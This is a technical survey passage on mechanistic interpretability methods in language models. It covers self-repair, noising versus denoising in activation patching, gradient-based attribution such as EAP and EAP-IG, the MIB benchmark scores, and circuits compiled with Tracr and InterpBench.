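In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair for a single head as the change in the answer's logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating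 a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

Possibly 30% of this repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains, so some self-repair happens without any other component replacing the head's function. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse what the preceding layer wrote even when nothing has been ablated. They saw this in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2.

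Because of self-repair, ablating one head usually understates what the head does in the intact model. A low score can mean that the head does little, or that other components compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this, because repair is incomplete and even 30% of a large effect is usually visible. Their view is reasonable for finding components that matter, but it doesn't make the ranking of components reliable.

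### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived exactly how the two directions of patching differ. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, and $M(a)$ a component's output on the clean prompt. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt but the component's output comes from the corrupted one. Noising and denoising measure

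$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \quad \text{(noising)}$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \quad \text{(denoising)}$$

NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. Both describe the same change in the component's output, from $M(a')$ to $M(a)$. The rest of the model starts from the clean prompt in the first case and from the corrupted prompt in the second. Subtracting PIE from NIE gives the interaction effect:

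$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. With the invented numbers from the earlier patching example, PIE is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, NIE is 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6, and INT is −0.4. The negative INT means that the component has a smaller effect when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt.

These names aren't standard. Judea Pearl originally defined the natural indirect effect with everything else at the baseline, which is PIE in this notation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow Tyler VanderWeele's convention, under which the "indirect effect" in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a PIE because it comes from denoising. When comparing papers, checking the direction of patching is safer than relying on the name.

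PIE is "pure" because the clean prompt can influence the run only through the patched component. Everything that bypasses the component, including the incoming residual stream and the other heads in its layer, keeps its corrupted value. But PIE still depends on context, which the corrupted run supplies. Saying that noising "contains" an interaction treats the corrupted run as the reference point, but one could equally start from NIE and write PIE = NIE − INT. Either way, INT measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from one prompt to the other.

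Its size has a limit. Switching prompts changes the component's output by a vector $\delta_M$ and the bypass by a vector $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the logit difference that the later layers produce from a residual stream $z$. The four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, and INT measures how far the effects of the two changes are from simply adding up. Suppose $\Psi$ is smooth, and let $\kappa$ be its greatest curvature in the parallelogram, meaning the size of its largest second derivative in any direction. Then

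$$|\text{INT}| \leq \kappa \, \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\|$$

so INT can be no larger than the curvature times the lengths of the two changes.

An example with single numbers shows why. Let $\Psi(z) = z^2$, start at $z = 0$, and let the component add 1 and the bypass add 2. On its own, the component raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. After the bypass has changed, the component raises the output from 4 to 9, an effect of 5. INT is the difference, 4, which equals the product of the two changes (1 × 2) times the second derivative of $z^2$, which is 2. If $\Psi$ were a straight line, the component would have the same effect in both cases and INT would be zero.

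Interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers respond almost linearly, and it is mostly zero in networks compiled from simple programs. The bound is only an upper limit and doesn't give the sign of INT.

### Two scores for head L9H9

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts. They paired each with a corrupted prompt that had the same structure but three unrelated names. For the name mover L9H9 they found

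$$\underbrace{0.294}_{\text{NIE}} = \underbrace{2.575}_{\text{PIE}} + \underbrace{(-2.281)}_{\text{INT}}$$

L9H9 ranks first in importance among the 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising. L9H6, another name mover, has the second-highest PIE, at 1.085, but its NIE of −0.473 ranks 142nd and suggests that the head is harmful.

Self-repair explains much of the low NIE. When L9H9 receives its corrupted value in a clean run, other heads still copy "Mary", and the negative heads have less to suppress. The high PIE may be inflated. Negative heads work by attending back to an earlier occurrence of the name the model is about to predict, and "Mary" doesn't occur in the corrupted prompt, so L9H9 can probably raise the logit of "Mary" with little suppression. If so, what the head adds in normal use lies between the NIE of 0.294 and the PIE of 2.575.

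A separate study, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026), supports the unusual result for L9H6. It measured how much each of ten heads from the circuit improved the prediction alongside every combination of the other nine. L9H6 made the prediction worse in its least favourable combination but improved it in others.

### AND, OR and other arrangements

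The logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain the gap between noising and denoising fit the new notation. Suppose an output of 1 requires both A and B (AND), or only one of them (OR). All values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A gives:

| Arrangement | Output after denoising A | Output after noising A | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
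| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Many IOI heads fit one of these rows. The induction head L5H5 has a PIE of 0.020 and an NIE of 1.082, so nearly all of its measured effect is interaction. This is expected in an AND arrangement, since the head's signal is useful only if later heads can act on it. The name movers have a high PIE and a negative INT, which looks like an OR arrangement.

The negative heads fit neither. L10H7 has a PIE of −1.614, an INT of +0.365 and an NIE of −1.249. L5H5 also has a positive INT, but the two heads behave very differently. L10H7 lowers the right answer's logit, and lowers it less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

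INT compares a head with the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't show which other heads are involved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measured the cross-interaction between pairs:

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = \text{NIE}(\{A, B\}) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

Here $\text{NIE}(\{A, B\})$ is the effect of noising both heads together. The cross-interaction is how much A's NIE changes once B is ablated. It is negative for an AND pair, because removing the second head does no further damage, and positive for an OR pair, because each head becomes essential when the other is gone. INT has the opposite signs.

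All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head had negative cross-interactions, and the most negative was −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. This supports the original account, in which the three earlier types of head detect the repeated name and the S-inhibition heads pass on the result.

The results for backup heads were less consistent. Ablating the name movers raised the NIE of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, as one would expect of a backup. L11H2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But for L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the NIE changed by less than 0.02. By this measure, these three don't stand in for the name movers, even though their INT is negative. This doesn't strictly contradict Wang and colleagues, who ranked heads by their direct effects after mean ablation, whereas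 these scores come from resampling and include later heads' responses.

The harm done by the negative heads depends on other heads. Ablating L8H6 halved the NIE of L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62, and ablating the name movers turned it positive, at +0.27. This makes sense for a head that suppresses copying, since it does harm only when other heads copy "Mary". Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate describes this relationship.

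MLP layers can overlap in the same way. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a span of years with a later year, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined.

### Ablating the circuit and ablating every head

The same arithmetic applies to large groups of heads. With resampling from the three-name prompts, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. The smaller ablation caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

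With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads were helping. If the two groups acted independently, ablating every head would cost 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The cross-interaction between the groups is −2.52, and apart from rounding it accounts for the whole gap:

$$3.68 \approx 4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52$$

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model predict the right name when the circuit is working. When the circuit was ablated, they began to push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

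If these prompts start near the usual average logit difference of 3.56, ablating every head reduces it to about −0.1, so the model still can't do the task without any heads. This near-absence of preference is expected when every head's output comes from a sentence about other people. Ablating only the circuit leaves a difference of about −1.2, a clear preference for "John". The remaining heads still carry information from the clean prompt, but the ablated circuit can no longer use it properly.

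This is a problem for any test that judges a circuit by how much damage removing it does, because a group whose removal does more damage doesn't necessarily contain more of the mechanism. It also complicates faithfulness, which is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit. The heads outside the circuit contribute to the full model's performance, but the loss of 1.44 from removing them depends on the circuit being intact.

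### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared how noising and denoising rank all the heads in a model. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
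| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Altered gender cue | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement was highest when the two prompts were nearly the same, as the bound suggests. Both IOI results are for GPT-2 small, so the difference between them shows how much agreement depends on the corrupted prompt. Agreement was low for larger models, so a researcher who patched in the other direction could choose very different heads.

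In GPT-2 small with three unrelated names, noising (NIE) underrates heads whose work other heads can take over. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Denoising (PIE) underrates heads that depend on other heads. It places only one of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26 (L5H5, in 19th place), while NIE places all nine there.

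The researchers attribute the low PIE scores to the corrupted prompt having no repeated name for these heads to act on. The choice of names probably also matters. Even if restoring an early head made the name movers avoid one name and copy another, the copied name would come from the corrupted prompt. The difference between "Mary" and "John", which is all the score measures, would change little.

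The rankings agree more when the corrupted prompt is more similar to the original, but this doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers only swapped the two names, the rankings agreed because both missed the same heads. Noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which it had ranked second when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interaction as a diagnostic rather than try to remove it. A large INT means that a head's score depends on the context, so ranking heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. Measuring INT only requires patching in both directions, while controlling for every interaction would require testing combinations of components, which is impractical in large models. The researchers also admit that they could interpret the IOI values because Wang and colleagues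 had already worked out the groups by knocking out many heads together. In a model whose components have less distinct roles, an INT score could mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

A small INT is weaker evidence than a large one, because it compares only two states of the rest of the model. L11H2 has an INT of 0.002, meaning that noising and denoising show it hurting the task by almost the same amount, yet it helps once the name movers are removed. Averages can also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the average.

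## Gradient estimates of patching and how they rank on larger models

Patching components one at a time requires a separate model run for each component and each pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the model has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Llama-3.2-1B, still a small model, has 386,713. Researchers therefore usually estimate patching effects from gradients, which one backward pass computes for all components at once. These estimates are often badly wrong about individual components, yet circuits built from them sometimes reproduce the model's behaviour better than circuits built from exact measurements.

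### A linear estimate of patching

Suppose a component outputs $z$ on the clean prompt and $z'$ on the corrupted one. Let $m(z)$ be the logit difference in the clean run as a function of that one output, with later components free to respond. The noising effect is $m(z) - m(z')$. If $z'$ is close to $z$, the tangent to $m$ at $z$ is a good stand-in for $m$ itself, and so

$$m(z) - m(z') \approx (z - z')^\top \nabla m(z)$$

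The gradient $\nabla m(z)$ lists how fast the logit difference changes with each number in $z$, so the estimated effect of patching is the change in activation times this gradient. Two forward passes record $z$ and $z'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Neel Nanda proposed this method and called it attribution patching. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run instead estimates the effect of denoising.

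Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to connections, as edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge from component $u$ to component $v$ adds $u$'s output to $v$'s input. Corrupting only that edge changes $v$'s input by $z'_u - z_u$, so the estimated effect is

$$(z_u - z'_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

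Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an older automated method that patches edges and discards those that barely affect the output. On two of three tasks, EAP agreed better with circuits that people had found by hand. This is odd because EAP only approximates the measurements that ACDC makes, and it did so poorly in a small model that completes Python docstrings. EAP scores there explained 27% of the variance in exact patching scores and overstated effects about twofold. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

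### Saturation and integrated gradients

A tangent is misleading when the metric is flat at the clean input but steep further away. Take

$$m = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $m$ rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 from there on. Let $x$ be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, a true effect of 1. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so attribution patching gives $2 \times 0 = 0$ and the component looks irrelevant. The slope at the corrupted point is 1, which gives an estimate of 2, twice the true effect.

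Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on attributing outputs to inputs, averages the slope along the path between the two points. Here the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which matches the true effect.

Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

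$$(z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_v m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{S}(e - e')\right)$$

The method runs the model on $S$ blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues used $S = 5$. In the example above, the five points are $x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6$ and $2$, with slopes 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. A second version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the components' outputs instead of the embeddings. It is slower because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

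EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the normal ones. Plain EAP can't use this measure because it takes gradients on the unpatched clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is therefore zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and judged the circuits by faithfulness. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is necessary for the task, and had kept many heads but left out all their inputs. EAP-IG avoided this. On IOI, however, circuits from exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6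 when they used the logit difference.

EAP-IG had an advantage over EAP even though its total estimation error was not consistently lower. Its scores correlated better with exact ones, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and its top 50 or so edges matched those from exact patching more closely. Errors among the thousands of unimportant edges matter little when choosing a small circuit.

The gradient can also be close to zero along parts of the straight path. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found this over the first and last fifths of the path for one IOI edge, so many of the averaged gradients carried no information. Their method uses the model's gradients to choose each step, and they report faithfulness gains of up to 17.7% on GPT-2 models.

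### Cancellation, curvature and frozen nonlinearities

Estimates can also fail when a component has opposing effects. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later components, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found this kind of cancellation in practice, along with saturation, and designed a method called AtP\* to correct both.

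AtP\* corrects for saturation in attention. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its queries and keys have almost no effect, though a large change could redirect it. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses gradients only from there to the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. AtP\* corrects for cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which takes one backward pass per layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −0.99 in the example, the direct effect of 1.0 becomes visible. In Pythia-12B, on a factual task about cities, most of the improvement for attention came from the saturation correction.

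Both corrections are meant to reduce false negatives, which are harder to catch than false positives. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter and then patching the top-ranked components exactly, which exposes false positives but misses any component ranked too low. They therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components together, which puts a statistical bound on the size of any effect the filter missed. Filtering saves a lot of computation on large models such as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

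Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error more generally. Writing $\delta = z' - z$ for the patch and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at $z$, the estimate leaves out

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

plus a smaller remainder. This is curvature times the square of the patch's size. Curvature in the later layers also produces the interaction effect of the previous section, so the gradient is least reliable where a component's exact score depends most on context.

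Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with it (0.04), and correcting for the activation function alone made the estimates worse. They instead compute the missing term for the whole network, which takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. A multi-step version splits the patch into smaller moves and corrects each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

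| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The corrections work well on IOI and hardly at all on factual recall, where the errors are largest. In GPT-2 small, one correction moves the early IOI head L4H11 from 27th under attribution patching to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th under exact patching. A single correction would not help in the ReLU example, because the second derivative is also zero at $x = 2$.

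Relevance patching (RelP), introduced by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) in *RelP*, changes the backward pass by treating several nonlinear parts of the model as constants. For instance, the GELU activation function multiplies an input $x$ by a gate $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient includes the slope of the gate, but RelP keeps only the gate's current value. It also treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constants, and halves the credit that passes through a product of two signals to avoid counting it twice. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

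Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. But its gate rule would still give 0 in the ReLU example, where the gate is shut on the clean prompt. RelP also freezes attention weights, so it passes no credit back to queries and keys, through which the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit steer the name movers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies RelP to single neurons.

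### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of these comparisons used different tasks and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, puts the methods on the same footing. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. (MIB also scores methods on a small model with a known circuit.)

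The table shows the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. All methods used resampling from corrupted prompts, and a dash means the method was too slow to run.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
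| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs does best on average across their two measures. But on the hardest task, ARC challenge in Llama, plain EAP has the best score in the table, even though it doesn't average gradients. Circuits built from whole components do badly partly because MIB counts a head or MLP layer as all its outgoing edges, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly.

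CMD depends little on how well a method finds small circuits. It covers circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges, weighting each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for nine-tenths of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would score 0.75, about the same as random edges. A method that failed completely on every circuit of up to 1% of the edges, but was perfect beyond 2%, would score below 0.02. The differences between 0.01 and 0.03 in the table could therefore hide large differences among circuits small enough for a person to study.

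Exact edge patching did worse on Qwen than this can explain. It measures the effects that gradient methods estimate, yet it scored 0.49, much worse than the 0.01 for EAP-IG on activations. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge separately, whereas testing a circuit means ablating thousands of edges together.

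The second reason can favour EAP-IG in particular. In the ReLU example, let $x$ be the sum of two components, $a$ and $b$, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Exact noising gives each a score of 0, because either one alone keeps $m$ at 1. EAP-IG on inputs blends the prompts, which moves $a$ and $b$ together. The average slope is again 0.5, so each component scores 0.5. These scores are wrong as estimates of single-component patching, but they are a better guide than the exact scores to which components a circuit should contain.

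Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is full of backup heads and exact patching did best there. Mueller and colleagues also tested a method that learns which edges to keep by ablating many at once. It scored 0.03 for IOI in Qwen but 0.20 for multiple choice, which was worse than all the edge-based gradient methods in the table. The small number of examples probably isn't the only cause either, since Hanna and colleagues saw a similar result on a task of naming categories ("diamonds, and other *gems*"). With KL divergence, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges in GPT-2 small, but exact patching did not. They warn that EAP-IG may have done so by missing heads that work against the right answer.

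### Gains since the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods that three teams submitted to MIB. One team recomputed EAP-IG's scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen, in line with the best earlier methods. On multiple choice in Llama, the method's CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.

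Another team averaged the scores of several methods and reached 0.04 on multiple choice in Qwen, slightly better than the previous best of 0.05. A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which gave 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. The baselines were already near zero on IOI, so there was little room for improvement on that task.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a much larger gain for JuntaLearner, a method that takes interactions between components into account. Summed over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, $1 - \text{CMD}$ was 9.1, against 1.0 for a rival called MAttr, which gives an average CMD of about 0.24 against 0.92. But MAttr's average is worse than that of random edges, because its circuits outperform the full model and CMD penalises this. The scores that Mueller and colleagues published are a better comparison. On the same twelve combinations, the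 average CMD is about 0.06 for EAP-IG on inputs, which selects edges, and about 0.31 for the integrated-gradient method that selects whole components. JuntaLearner also selects whole components, so it seems to improve on gradient methods that do the same, but not to match those that select edges.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD scores comparable to those of EAP-IG. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use no corrupted prompts. They look for directions shared by the gradients of many paraphrases, and they match or beat EAP methods on twelve tasks, though only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to prune circuits, then applied it to new tasks without further search. The program starts from EAP-IG's 3,000 highest-ranked edges, but a fresh search for each task still finds smaller circuits with less computation. EAP-IG remains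 the usual starting point, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as the default.

Yet EAP-IG does poorly when the circuit has to be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with ACDC on models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With as many edges as ACDC used, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, whereas ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. Syed and colleagues found the opposite for EAP, but they measured agreement with hand-found circuits. The 2026 result is compatible with the MIB scores, which depend mainly on large circuits. ACDC has the advantage of remeasuring as it prunes, so it can detect when removing one edge makes another essential.

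Finding a circuit for a single prompt is harder still. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one question from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, 26% of the total, to beat random selection. Using more integration steps did not help. Wu and Barez blame EAP-IG's failure to account for combinations of edges, as well as gradient noise, which averaging over many prompts would normally reduce.

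They then ran EAP-IG on paraphrases of the question and kept the circuit that best reproduced the answer to the original. Across MMLU, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question. So small circuits that reproduce much of an answer do exist, but EAP-IG missed them when run on the original question alone. However, because each circuit was chosen from many candidates for its faithfulness score, that score is weaker evidence that the model uses that circuit.

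### Heads in models of 70 billion parameters

MIB stops at 8 billion parameters, but an earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and related methods scaled well to this model, identifying a small set of heads and MLP layers that act on the output. Some of these heads attend to the label of the correct answer and copy it. The researchers had less success explaining the heads. They could describe part of what these heads attend to as a position in a list, such as the third item, but this description explained the heads' behaviour only partially when random labels replaced the usual A, B, C and D.

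Head-level work in 2025 and 2026 has covered open models of about the same size. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studies heads in the middle layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that attend to list items that meet some condition. The researchers patched such a head's query vector from one prompt into another with a different list and a different condition. The head then picked out the items in the second list that met the first condition. This directly tests what the query represents, so it is a stronger check than a high attribution score. It doesn't test whether the heads make up the whole circuit for the task.

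*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studies a kind of consistency in 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. After a model answers "Yes" or "No" to "Is chess a sport?", that answer shifts its reply to a different question about chess. Armstrong fixed the first answer, measured the shift in the second, and used attribution patching to rank the heads that carry the influence. The questions covered activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong then checked the ranking by patching the top heads on questions about subjects not used to select them.

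In the three base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned ones, the top ten heads carried the whole effect. In the models with 70 to 73 billion parameters they carried 28–40%, while ten random heads carried at most 10% in any model. The ranking had therefore found heads that matter, but in the largest models most of the effect ran through other heads. The computation may be more spread out at that size, or gradients may rank heads less accurately. In one 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the heads' effects.

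None of these studies tested faithfulness in a 70-billion-parameter model by ablating everything outside the chosen heads. The evidence on the gradient estimates also comes from smaller models. Zhang and Wang compared them with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Kramár and colleagues did so in models of up to 12 billion.

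## Networks whose circuit is known in advance

When a method finds a circuit in a language model, researchers have no known correct circuit to compare it with. Even the 26-head IOI circuit, the usual standard of comparison, came from patching experiments, and Wang and colleagues could not say what it was missing. Researchers have therefore built networks with circuits they chose in advance, so that they can check whether each edge a method reports is correct.

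### Compiled and trained networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. An elementwise operation acts on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation picks out certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

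The main example is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to and including each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and computes which values each node can take. It translates each node into an MLP or attention block from a hand-designed library, and assigns the blocks to layers so that no operation runs before its inputs are ready. It then reserves an orthogonal subspace of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, and writes out the weights. The compiled example has a 14-dimensional stream, with 12 dimensions for the input embeddings and one each for the marks and the averages. One MLP layer and one attention head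 perform the whole computation. Two more layers do nothing and are included only because the architecture must alternate between attention and MLP layers.

The circuit is known because it is the program the network was built to run. Unlike a trained network, though, this one has sparse weights, no layer normalisation, and a separate direction for each variable. Lindner and colleagues claim only that training could in principle produce such weights. They also trained a projection to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions.

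InterpBench, a collection released in 2024, trains networks using the interchange interventions described in the first section. The researcher assigns each variable of a program to a place in the network and swaps the activation there between two inputs. Training penalises the network unless its output matches the program's output after the same swap. A strict version also penalises the network when a swap outside the circuit changes the output. The researcher still chooses the circuit, but the weights come from gradient descent, which makes these networks closer to ordinary ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the collection contains 86 programs.

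### How well methods recover the known edges

ACDC, the pruning method from the previous section, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value an edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise it restores the edge. Each test runs on the network with all previously deleted edges removed. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

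Compiled networks were among the first tests of ACDC. The paper that introduced the method reports that it "fully recovers" the circuit of a toy model (quoted in Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). The MIB benchmark doesn't include ACDC but tests the attribution methods on a known circuit.

Mueller and colleagues trained one network in the InterpBench style. It has six layers with four heads each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training took 70 hours on one H100 GPU. Since they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can score methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table also gives each method's circuit-model distance (CMD) for IOI in GPT-2 small,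 where 0 is best.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
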